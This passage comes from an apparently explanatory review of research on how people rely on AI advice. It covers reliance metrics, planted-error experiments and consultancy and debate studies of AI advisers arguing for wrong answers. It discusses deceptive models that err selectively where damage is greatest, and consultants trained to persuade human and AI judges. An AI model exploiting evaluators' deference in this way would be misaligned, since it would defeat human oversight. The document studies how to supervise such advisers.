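Putting the two extremes of *c* into the formula gives the highest and lowest possible accuracy. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often, so their expected accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 66.7% of the time, the results are as follows.

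| Share of advice followed | Lowest accuracy | Unable to tell right advice from wrong | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

For 90% reliance, Jakubik and colleagues print a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, which appears to be a mistake. A person who rejects only 10% of the advice can't be more than 10 percentage points above or below the AI's accuracy, so the range has to be 56.7% to 76.7%.

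They also expected people to score near the middle of the range. At 66.7% reliance, the middle score is also 66.7%, well above the 55.6% that someone would get by following a random two-thirds of the advice. A score near the middle would therefore mean that people could partly tell good advice from bad.

The formula also implies that people can improve on the AI only if they follow more than a fraction 2*a* − 1 of its advice. This minimum is a third for the AI in the table, but 96% for an AI that is right 98% of the time. Anyone who rejects more than 4% of the more accurate AI's advice is bound to do worse than that AI alone.

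Accuracy is just as poor a guide to reliance. With the AI in the table, a final accuracy of 70% is possible at any level of reliance from 36.7% to 96.7%. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that two remedies can therefore look equally effective even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often. They add that when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, a remedy can raise accuracy just by making them follow more of the advice, right or wrong.

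### When following wrong advice is reasonable

People have to decide whether to follow advice before they know whether it is wrong, so following wrong advice may have been the best choice at the time. Measures of overreliance still count every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure.

Suppose a rater and an AI disagree on 100 two-option items. The AI is right on 75 of them, but the rater can't tell which.

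| Policy | Right answers | Agreement when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 75 | 100% |
| Follow a random three-quarters | 62.5 | 75% |
| Never follow the AI | 25 | 0% |

A rater who follows a random three-quarters of the verdicts will, on average, follow 56.25 of the 75 right ones and reject 6.25 of the 25 wrong ones, giving 62.5 right answers. In this example, raters who show more overreliance by the usual measure get more answers right.

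*In Search of Verifiability* makes the same objection with two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same recommendation for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A measure based on outcomes counts following the AI as appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. The paper calls this "outcome-graded" reliance. It prefers a "strategy-graded" definition, under which people should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. If a person is usually right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person is right to follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong.

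How well people can use an AI's advice depends on what they know about the AI. If they know only its past accuracy, they can do no better than always following it or never following it. If they also know where it tends to fail, they can override it in those cases, as photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

This objection is a particular problem for experiments with planted errors. Suppose that on a two-option task an evaluator is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the evaluator wrong on 29.4% of items, and the reverse on 1.4%, so the AI is right in about 95% of their disagreements. If an experimenter then makes half of the advice wrong, the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements, and the best simple policy changes from always following it to never following it. An evaluator who defers to the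 AI for good reasons in everyday work will look badly over-reliant in this experiment, at least until they notice that its advice has become much worse.

### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer the objection by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker knows how often each kind of advice is right and always makes the choice with the best expected score, but can't see the correct answers in advance.

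For example, suppose that raters in the 100 disagreements now have one clue, whether the AI cites a source. The AI cites a source for 70 of its verdicts and is right in 63 of those. It cites nothing for the other 30 and is right in 12. Raters follow 60 of the verdicts with a source and 20 of those without, choosing at random within each group.

**Reliance level.** This is the switch rate under another name. Here it is 80%.

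The rational baseline is the score an evaluator would get from the better of two policies: always following the AI or always keeping their own answer. Always following the AI gives a score of 75.

Under the rational benchmark, the ideal person uses the clue, following the 70 verdicts with a source and rejecting the other 30. This gives 63 + 18 = 81 right answers. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 70%, so the raters, at 80%, over-rely on the AI.

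The raters follow 80 verdicts and score 69. An ideal person who had to follow the same number would take all 70 with a source and ten of the others, for an expected score of 63 + 4 + 12 = 79.

The raters score 12 points below the benchmark, and the intermediate score of 79 splits this gap into two losses. Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often, is 81 − 79 = 2 points. Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong items, is 79 − 69 = 10 points. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 6 points, to make experiments comparable. The split resembles the one between the criterion and d′ in signal detection, but it measures each problem by how much it lowers the score.

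These raters accept 18 of the 25 wrong verdicts, or 72%. The ideal person accepts seven, or 28%, because seven of the verdicts with a source are wrong and there is no sign that they are. Only the 44-point difference is a failure to use the available information.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have achieved little.

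Another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, was badly suited to its research question because the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it outperformed them in every condition. Even the ideal person gained hardly anything from human judgment. In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who judged first and then saw the advice came closer to the appropriate reliance level than people who saw it from the start, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

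The benchmark is hard to calculate when every item is different, because there are no repeated cases to show how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main analyses in effect assume that the ideal person can learn the right answer to each item, which sets the benchmark as high as it can go and probably exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious benchmark, which they calculated by grouping similar items. The method also requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI, and it assumes that they choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit ratings on a scale.

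### People can accept many errors and still underuse the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), a working paper, measured how people checking facts respond to an AI's stated confidence. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements taken from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true, and explained this to participants. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgment and saw the right answer after each statement.

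People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But the curve shows that they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the displayed probability was 50%, the AI's estimate favored neither answer, and people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

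People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements with a displayed probability of 100% than on those at 50%. They still overrode the confident predictions too often, although the drop in effort looks like complacency.

The main reason seems to be that people overestimated their own knowledge. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1 points. An earlier study found the opposite among radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own judgment. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

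People can underuse AI advice overall and still accept many of its mistakes, as many experiments find they do. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 statements, and people follow 72 of the 90 right predictions and seven of the ten wrong ones. They accept 70% of the wrong advice, which many papers would report as serious overreliance. But they also reject 18 right predictions and catch only three errors, so they get 75 statements right, when they would have got 90 by following the AI every time.

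The form of the advice probably matters too, since the AI in this experiment gave only a number, without the arguments that the adviser in the COVID-19 study offered.

Overriding an AI reduces accuracy more as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate people would be if they responded in the same way to probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone would classify 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly, while people who saw its predictions would classify 83.0% correctly.

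### When accepted errors still matter

The calculations so far treat accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equally bad, but often one does more harm than the other. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the AI is right 75 times and nothing shows which. If its advice is that two medicines are safe to take together, wrongly accepting it might do ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. Always following the AI would then cause 25 × 10 = 250 units of harm, and never following it would cause 75. With these stakes, following the AI makes sense only if it is more than about 91% likely to be right. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this difference because it measures losses in whatever score the experimenter chooses. An experiment that pays participants the same for every correct answer treats all mistakes as equally bad.

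The benchmark for good reliance also depends on what the human evaluator is for. Raees and Papangelis argue that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it, even if they score well. *In Search of Verifiability* favours grading reliance by strategy, but concedes that a person who defers because of the AI's past record can never do better than the AI alone. If a rater's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, always following it adds nothing, however sensible each decision was.

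The case for deference assumes that the AI's record is a fair guide to its next answer, so it is weakest when the adviser may be trying to mislead. Agarwal and colleagues used a calibrated AI and politically neutral statements, and they leave the case of conflicting aims to future research. A deceptive model could be right on 99 routine items and wrong on the one where an error does the most damage. An evaluator who followed it because of its 99% accuracy would accept that error too. In this setting, agreement when the AI is wrong is a useful measure in its own right, because it estimates how likely evaluators are to accept a piece of bad advice, however rarely the AI gives any. The estimate depends on the planted errors, though, and a model that chose when to mislead might pick errors that are much harder to catch.

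## How often people accept planted wrong answers

In experiments, people have accepted wrong advice from about a fifth to about four-fifths of the time. The rates vary partly because people behaved differently and partly because experimenters counted and compared different things.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a chatbot answered reasoning puzzles either correctly or with the tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

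In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About two-thirds of them had a chat window they could use or ignore.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 54.4% | 52.8% | |
| Followed the advice after opening the chat | 92.7% | 79.8% | |
| Gave the right answer, over all trials | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

The 79.8% covers only the trials in which people chose to consult the chatbot, and it includes people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The change in accuracy over all trials avoids both problems. Wrong advice lowered it by 14.3 percentage points. If the advice affected only the people who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

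People rejected wrong advice more often than right advice. The rates at which they followed each give a d′ of 0.62 (the signal-detection measure of how well they told the two apart), close to the 0.67 of the judges in the COVID-19 consultancy study. Their criterion was −1.14, compared with −0.66 for those judges, so people who consulted the chatbot were even more inclined to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

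The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), although the limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the chatbot more.

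The averages combine two quite different groups and describe neither well. In the same experiment, 170 people consulted the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether its advice was right. The other 315 consulted it at least twice. Without a time limit, they solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the advice was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

### Questions the AI gets wrong

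Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using the six film questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the second experiment, Study 1b, with 310 participants, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%.

Study 2 added confidence ratings and paid half of its 812 participants for accuracy. The shares of wrong answers below are 100% minus the other two published averages.

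| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 28% | 55% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, unpaid | 10% | 89% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, paid | 33% | 46% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, paid | 17% | 81% | 2% | 73.5 |

Among unpaid participants, those with the AI were right about a third as often and two and a half times as confident.

In Study 4, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically because people who ask for advice may already have decided to take it. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% and right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. Of that 54-point rise, 34 points correspond to fewer "I don't know" answers and 20 to fewer right answers.

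Since nearly all the advice was wrong, these experiments show how far people defer to an AI but not whether they can tell good advice from bad. Without an acceptance rate for correct advice, d′ cannot be calculated. Someone who believes everything an AI tells them could give the same answers as someone who usually spots its mistakes but knows nothing about these films. The published results also count wrong answers rather than answers that match the AI's, so the 92% includes some mistakes that people made on their own.

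### What payment changes

Participants in the film experiments relied somewhat less on the AI when they were paid. In Study 2, unpaid participants asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, and paid participants on 4.93. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment before every question, the averages were 5.27 and 4.53. Payment also raised the share of right answers among people with access to the AI in all three experiments that tested it, from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14%. These shares were still well below the 27% to 33% that people achieved without AI.

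In Studies 3 and 4, payment did not affect the accuracy of people without AI, so the gain among people with AI must have come from how they used the advice rather than from knowing more about films.

The puzzle experiments suggest a different explanation. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People in this group who opened the chat followed 57.7% of wrong advice, compared with 80.0% in the control group, and slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%). Their d′ was 1.22, compared with 0.31 in the control group, which looks like a large improvement in telling good advice from bad.

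But the group also did much better on the one puzzle that each person solved without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong advice | Loss | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points | 28% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points | 29% |

By this measure, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. The losses are imprecise because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided, and the difference between 11.7 and 18.7 points could easily be chance. Payment and feedback probably made people work harder on the puzzles, so that those who found the right answer rejected advice that contradicted it. In the film experiments, working harder couldn't help people recall a detail they had never noticed, so payment could help only by making them more willing to answer without the AI.

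The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because each participant received both or neither. Payment alone doesn't remove overreliance. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) paid participants according to their decisions and found that they followed AI advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often cost the participants money and also affected third parties.

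### Radiologists and physicians

Professionals might do better, since they know the subject and are used to being responsible for their decisions. In the best-known test, a mammography experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, a supposed AI gave 27 radiologists some wrong suggestions. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly.

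| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. Experience noticeably improved accuracy only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong.

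These differences compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, so they include the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, accuracy with wrong advice was 14 points lower than without AI, but 40 points lower than with right advice. Part of the radiologists' difference likewise reflects help from the right suggestions.

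The same issue affects a more recent trial with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who, in the summer of 2025, worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

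Physicians whose advice contained errors named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of their reasoning at an average of 73.3% for the group given errors and 84.9% for the other. Statistical adjustment widened the gap from 14.4 to 18.3 percentage points for first-choice diagnoses and from 11.6 to 14.0 for reasoning.

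The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap in first-choice diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points, twice the overall 14.4. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from wrong advice and how much from the lack of correct advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians. It shows that physicians can still be misled after a 20-hour course, but the course may still have helped.

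Other evidence suggests that experience partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. General reasoning ability may have a similar effect. In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of fluid intelligence had 77% lower odds of following wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more had higher odds. These are correlations, and people who do well on such a test are also more likely to solve the puzzle themselves.

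The evidence is less clear on whether professionals defer more to machines than to people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that credited the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases, perhaps because physicians are used to taking a colleague's opinion seriously. Klingbeil and colleagues, by contrast, attribute overreliance in their experiment to the mere knowledge that the advice came from an AI.

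### Random advice about friend and foe

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people on a task where they could not go back and check. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight photographs for less than a second each, every one marked with an ally or enemy symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an ally or an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile.

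A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with the participant's decision, and the participant had two chances to change it. According to the Houston Herald, 135 people took part in the first experiment and 423 in the second. The researchers told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. They also showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of drone strikes, so that they would take the task seriously.

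According to UC Merced's summary of the study (2024), people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed with them. A human-looking robot was only slightly more persuasive than a box-shaped one. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their choice and felt more certain of it. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on first choices to about 50% on final choices.

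Those figures are not quite consistent. If the robot disagreed on half of the trials and people switched two-thirds of the time whether or not their first answer was right, accuracy would have fallen only to about 57%. The robot may have disagreed on more than half of the trials, or people may have given up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

People in this experiment would have done best to ignore the robot, but they couldn't have known that. They never learned whether a choice was right, and the task was hard enough that they could reasonably doubt their memory. Someone who guessed that the robot was right 80% of the time would have been sensible to follow it. The result is better evidence that people give an unfamiliar machine the benefit of the doubt than that they stop thinking when it gives advice. Still, most people deferred to the robot despite the apparent stakes and the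 warning about its limits.

### Experiments that found resistance or underuse

People deferred much less in many experiments. In the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants mostly kept their right answers. People underused good advice in both the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined and the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues.

Professionals underuse AI too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The researchers did not plant errors, so all the wrong advice came from the AI's own mistakes.

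The AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physician and the AI disagreed, with one of them right, in 219 cases.

| | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 171 | 110 (RAIR 64.3%) |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong | 48 | 31 (RSR 64.6%) |

The physicians gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice but rejected right advice 61 times. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements, and would have been right in 171 if they had always adopted the AI's answer. The d′ for these disagreements is 0.74 and the criterion is almost zero, so the physicians did not lean towards either accepting or rejecting the advice. They underused it, because the AI was right in 78% of the disagreements.

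A trial of open-ended diagnosis may show even stronger underreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may instead have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers, which would not count as underreliance.

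### Advice that comes with reasons

Bare predictions seem easier to reject than advice that comes with an argument. In the dermatology study, physicians judged whether each source the AI cited supported its answer, and how much they relied on the AI depended heavily on that judgment.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
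| Kept own right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was generally a good strategy, because the AI was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Wrong answers with plausible sources may have come from harder questions, where the physicians were less sure. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may also have read its sources more generously.

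*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized field experiment on written reasons. In it, 228 people screened 48 proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social-impact projects. Lane's earlier description, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations*, lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners, who made 3,002 decisions in total. Some screeners worked without AI, others saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third group also saw the AI's written reasons.

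*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) found that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations that gave no reasons than they made alone. When the same recommendations included reasons, screeners followed them more often but made no better decisions than they did alone. At least some of the extra compliance therefore seems to have been with recommendations they should have rejected. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

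Unlike the others, this experiment appears to have used the AI's own recommendations, without planted errors, and whether an early-stage idea deserves to advance is partly a matter of opinion. The experiment can show that reasons raise compliance without improving decisions, but not how often people accept advice that the researchers know is wrong. Researchers could measure that by planting a few recommendations with clear factual mistakes, such as a claim that a proposal lacks a budget when it has one.

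### Why the results differ

For each experiment, the table shows the share of right answers that people lost when the advice was wrong. Where people answered before seeing the advice, this share is 1 − RSR. In the other experiments, it is the drop in accuracy divided by unaided accuracy, which gives a rough minimum.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Baseline | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
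| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, unpaid | Nearly all | Separate group | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Half | First answers | 51% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, paid | Nearly all | Separate group | 48% |
| Chanda and colleagues | About an eighth | First answers | 35% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Half | Separate group | 31% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | Half | First answers | 28% |
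| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | Varied | First answers | 20% |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | A sixth | Separate group | 16% |

The 31% for the puzzles is low mainly because people opened the chat only about half the time. Assuming those who opened it would have been as accurate alone as everyone else, the figure for them is about 59%. That puts both chatbot experiments near the top of the table, along with the persuasive adviser in the COVID-19 study. The rows nearer the bottom come mostly from experiments that showed a label or a prediction. A fluent answer with a justification may be harder to resist, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

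How easily people can check the advice probably also matters. Vicente and Matute's participants could see for themselves whether an image contained more dark or light cells, and those without AI were right about 93% of the time on the images that the AI got wrong. By contrast, few people can check the colour of a cartoon turtle from memory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. But people don't always defer on tasks they do poorly alone. Those judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing on their own, yet they kept most of their right answers.

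That may be because they had already committed to an answer, whereas people in the film and puzzle experiments could read the AI's reply before forming a view. Experiments that vary the timing have had mixed results, so timing is at most part of the explanation.

Expertise explains differences within studies better than differences between them. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than beginners did, but the dermatology physicians gave up a larger share of their right answers than the laypeople judging hotel reviews did. The physicians' AI was more accurate and cited medical sources, so they had better reason to change their minds.

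People deferred to the AI most in the film experiments, where its advice was wrong most often, even though frequent errors might be expected to make people distrust it. Participants in those experiments got no feedback and had little chance of discovering how bad the advice was. In the puzzle experiment that gave both feedback and payment, people rejected wrong advice twice as often.

In all these experiments, the AI advice was wrong much more often than a good working system's would be. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists who use such a system have more reason to trust it than the participants in these experiments had, so they might accept an even larger share of its errors.

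## How evaluators respond to an AI assigned to argue for the wrong answer

In most of the experiments described so far, the wrong advice was an answer, sometimes with a short justification. An AI built or instructed to mislead could also, for example, select its evidence and answer each of the evaluator's doubts. Consultancy tests how evaluators cope with such an adviser. The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues used this method, which comes from earlier research on debate.

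### How a consultancy works

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read.

1. The judge read a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and estimated the probability of each.
2. Chance decided, with even odds, which answer the adviser (the "consultant") had to defend. The consultant could read the whole story.
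3. The consultant wrote up to 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 could be quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a consultant could leave out awkward passages but couldn't invent helpful ones.
4. The judge replied with questions or objections, revised the probabilities, and either asked for another round or stopped. Each extra round cost the judge a small part of their score.
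5. The judge's last probabilities counted as the verdict.

Random assignment determines when the advice is wrong, which makes this a planted-error experiment and keeps wrong advice from being concentrated on hard questions. The stories were fiction, so general knowledge helped little and judges nearly always began close to 50%. Judges who ended up agreeing with a wrong answer had therefore rarely held it beforehand.

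Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate, in which two advisers who have both read the story defend opposite answers. A debater who hides a damaging passage risks having the opponent quote it. If judges are more accurate after debates than after consultancies, the second adviser must have helped. Michael and colleagues also describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an everyday user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

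### Human consultants and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the advisers. The table shows the share of sessions in which judges chose the right answer.

| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy | Consultant defends right answer | Consultant defends wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
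| Human | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

The 88% figure is an estimate that assumes an even split between right and wrong assignments. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one, because it argued so poorly for wrong answers.

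These judges could tell right advice from wrong much better than those in the COVID-19 study. Their d′, the signal-detection measure of this ability, was about 1.4 with human consultants and 1.8 with GPT-4, compared with 0.67 in the COVID-19 study. They had verified quotations, and they learned the right answer after every session, so they could get better at spotting lies.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges chose wrong answers. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence from the story. The researchers conclude that more skilled advisers should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

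The 10-point advantage of human debate over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time, so the comparison is not cleanly randomised.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested the prediction about skill using language models as advisers. Recchia and colleagues report that the judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that one of Khan's judges, itself an AI model, sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. That much agreement limits accuracy. If consultants argue for the right answer in 50 of 100 sessions and the wrong answer in the other 50, a judge who agrees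 90 times must accept at least 40 wrong answers, and so can be right at most 60 times.

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks. Besides assigning the adviser an answer to defend, they tried open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges were not consistently more accurate overall with debate than with open consultancy. They did better with debate when the model's preferred answer was wrong, but worse when it was right.

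### Hearing the other side

Unlike consultancy, debate gives a judge an argument for the other answer and an opponent who can rebut false claims. Arnesen and colleagues used two further kinds of consultancy to separate these two features. They trained a small language model to argue about the same type of story, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts.

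| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One argument, for an assigned answer (single consultancy) | 68% |
| An argument for each answer, judged separately and then averaged (ensembled consultancy) | 72% |
| An argument for each answer, written independently and shown together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| Two advisers who can respond to each other (debate) | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate arose without any rebuttal. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, as after two-round debates. Either these debaters were bad at rebuttal or the judge made little use of it.

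Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to persuade the judge. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of sessions before this training and 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first. For the consultant, success with this judge predicted success with a different AI judge much less well than it did for debaters, so the consultant had probably learned some tricks that worked only on the judge it trained against. Training the debaters, by contrast, raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points.

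Most experiments with planted errors only prompt a model to defend a wrong answer, so they may underestimate how often people would accept wrong answers from a model that training had made persuasive.

### AI models as judges

Developers often use AI models to grade other models, so it matters whether these graders also defer to the AI they are judging. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

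*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested people and AI models on the same material. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements. The experiment had 507 human participants across five conditions, and each person in the consultancy and debate conditions judged one session.

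| Judge | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 76.6% | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, while consultancy made them more confident but no more accurate. However, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 80 people in the consultancy group and 92 in the debate group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

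Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, answered most questions correctly on its own, and the consultant's arguments lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Debate lowered it by about 6 points, though that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers also instructed the same model to start from a true or a false general belief about each topic. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one, so the consultant could evidently persuade it to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

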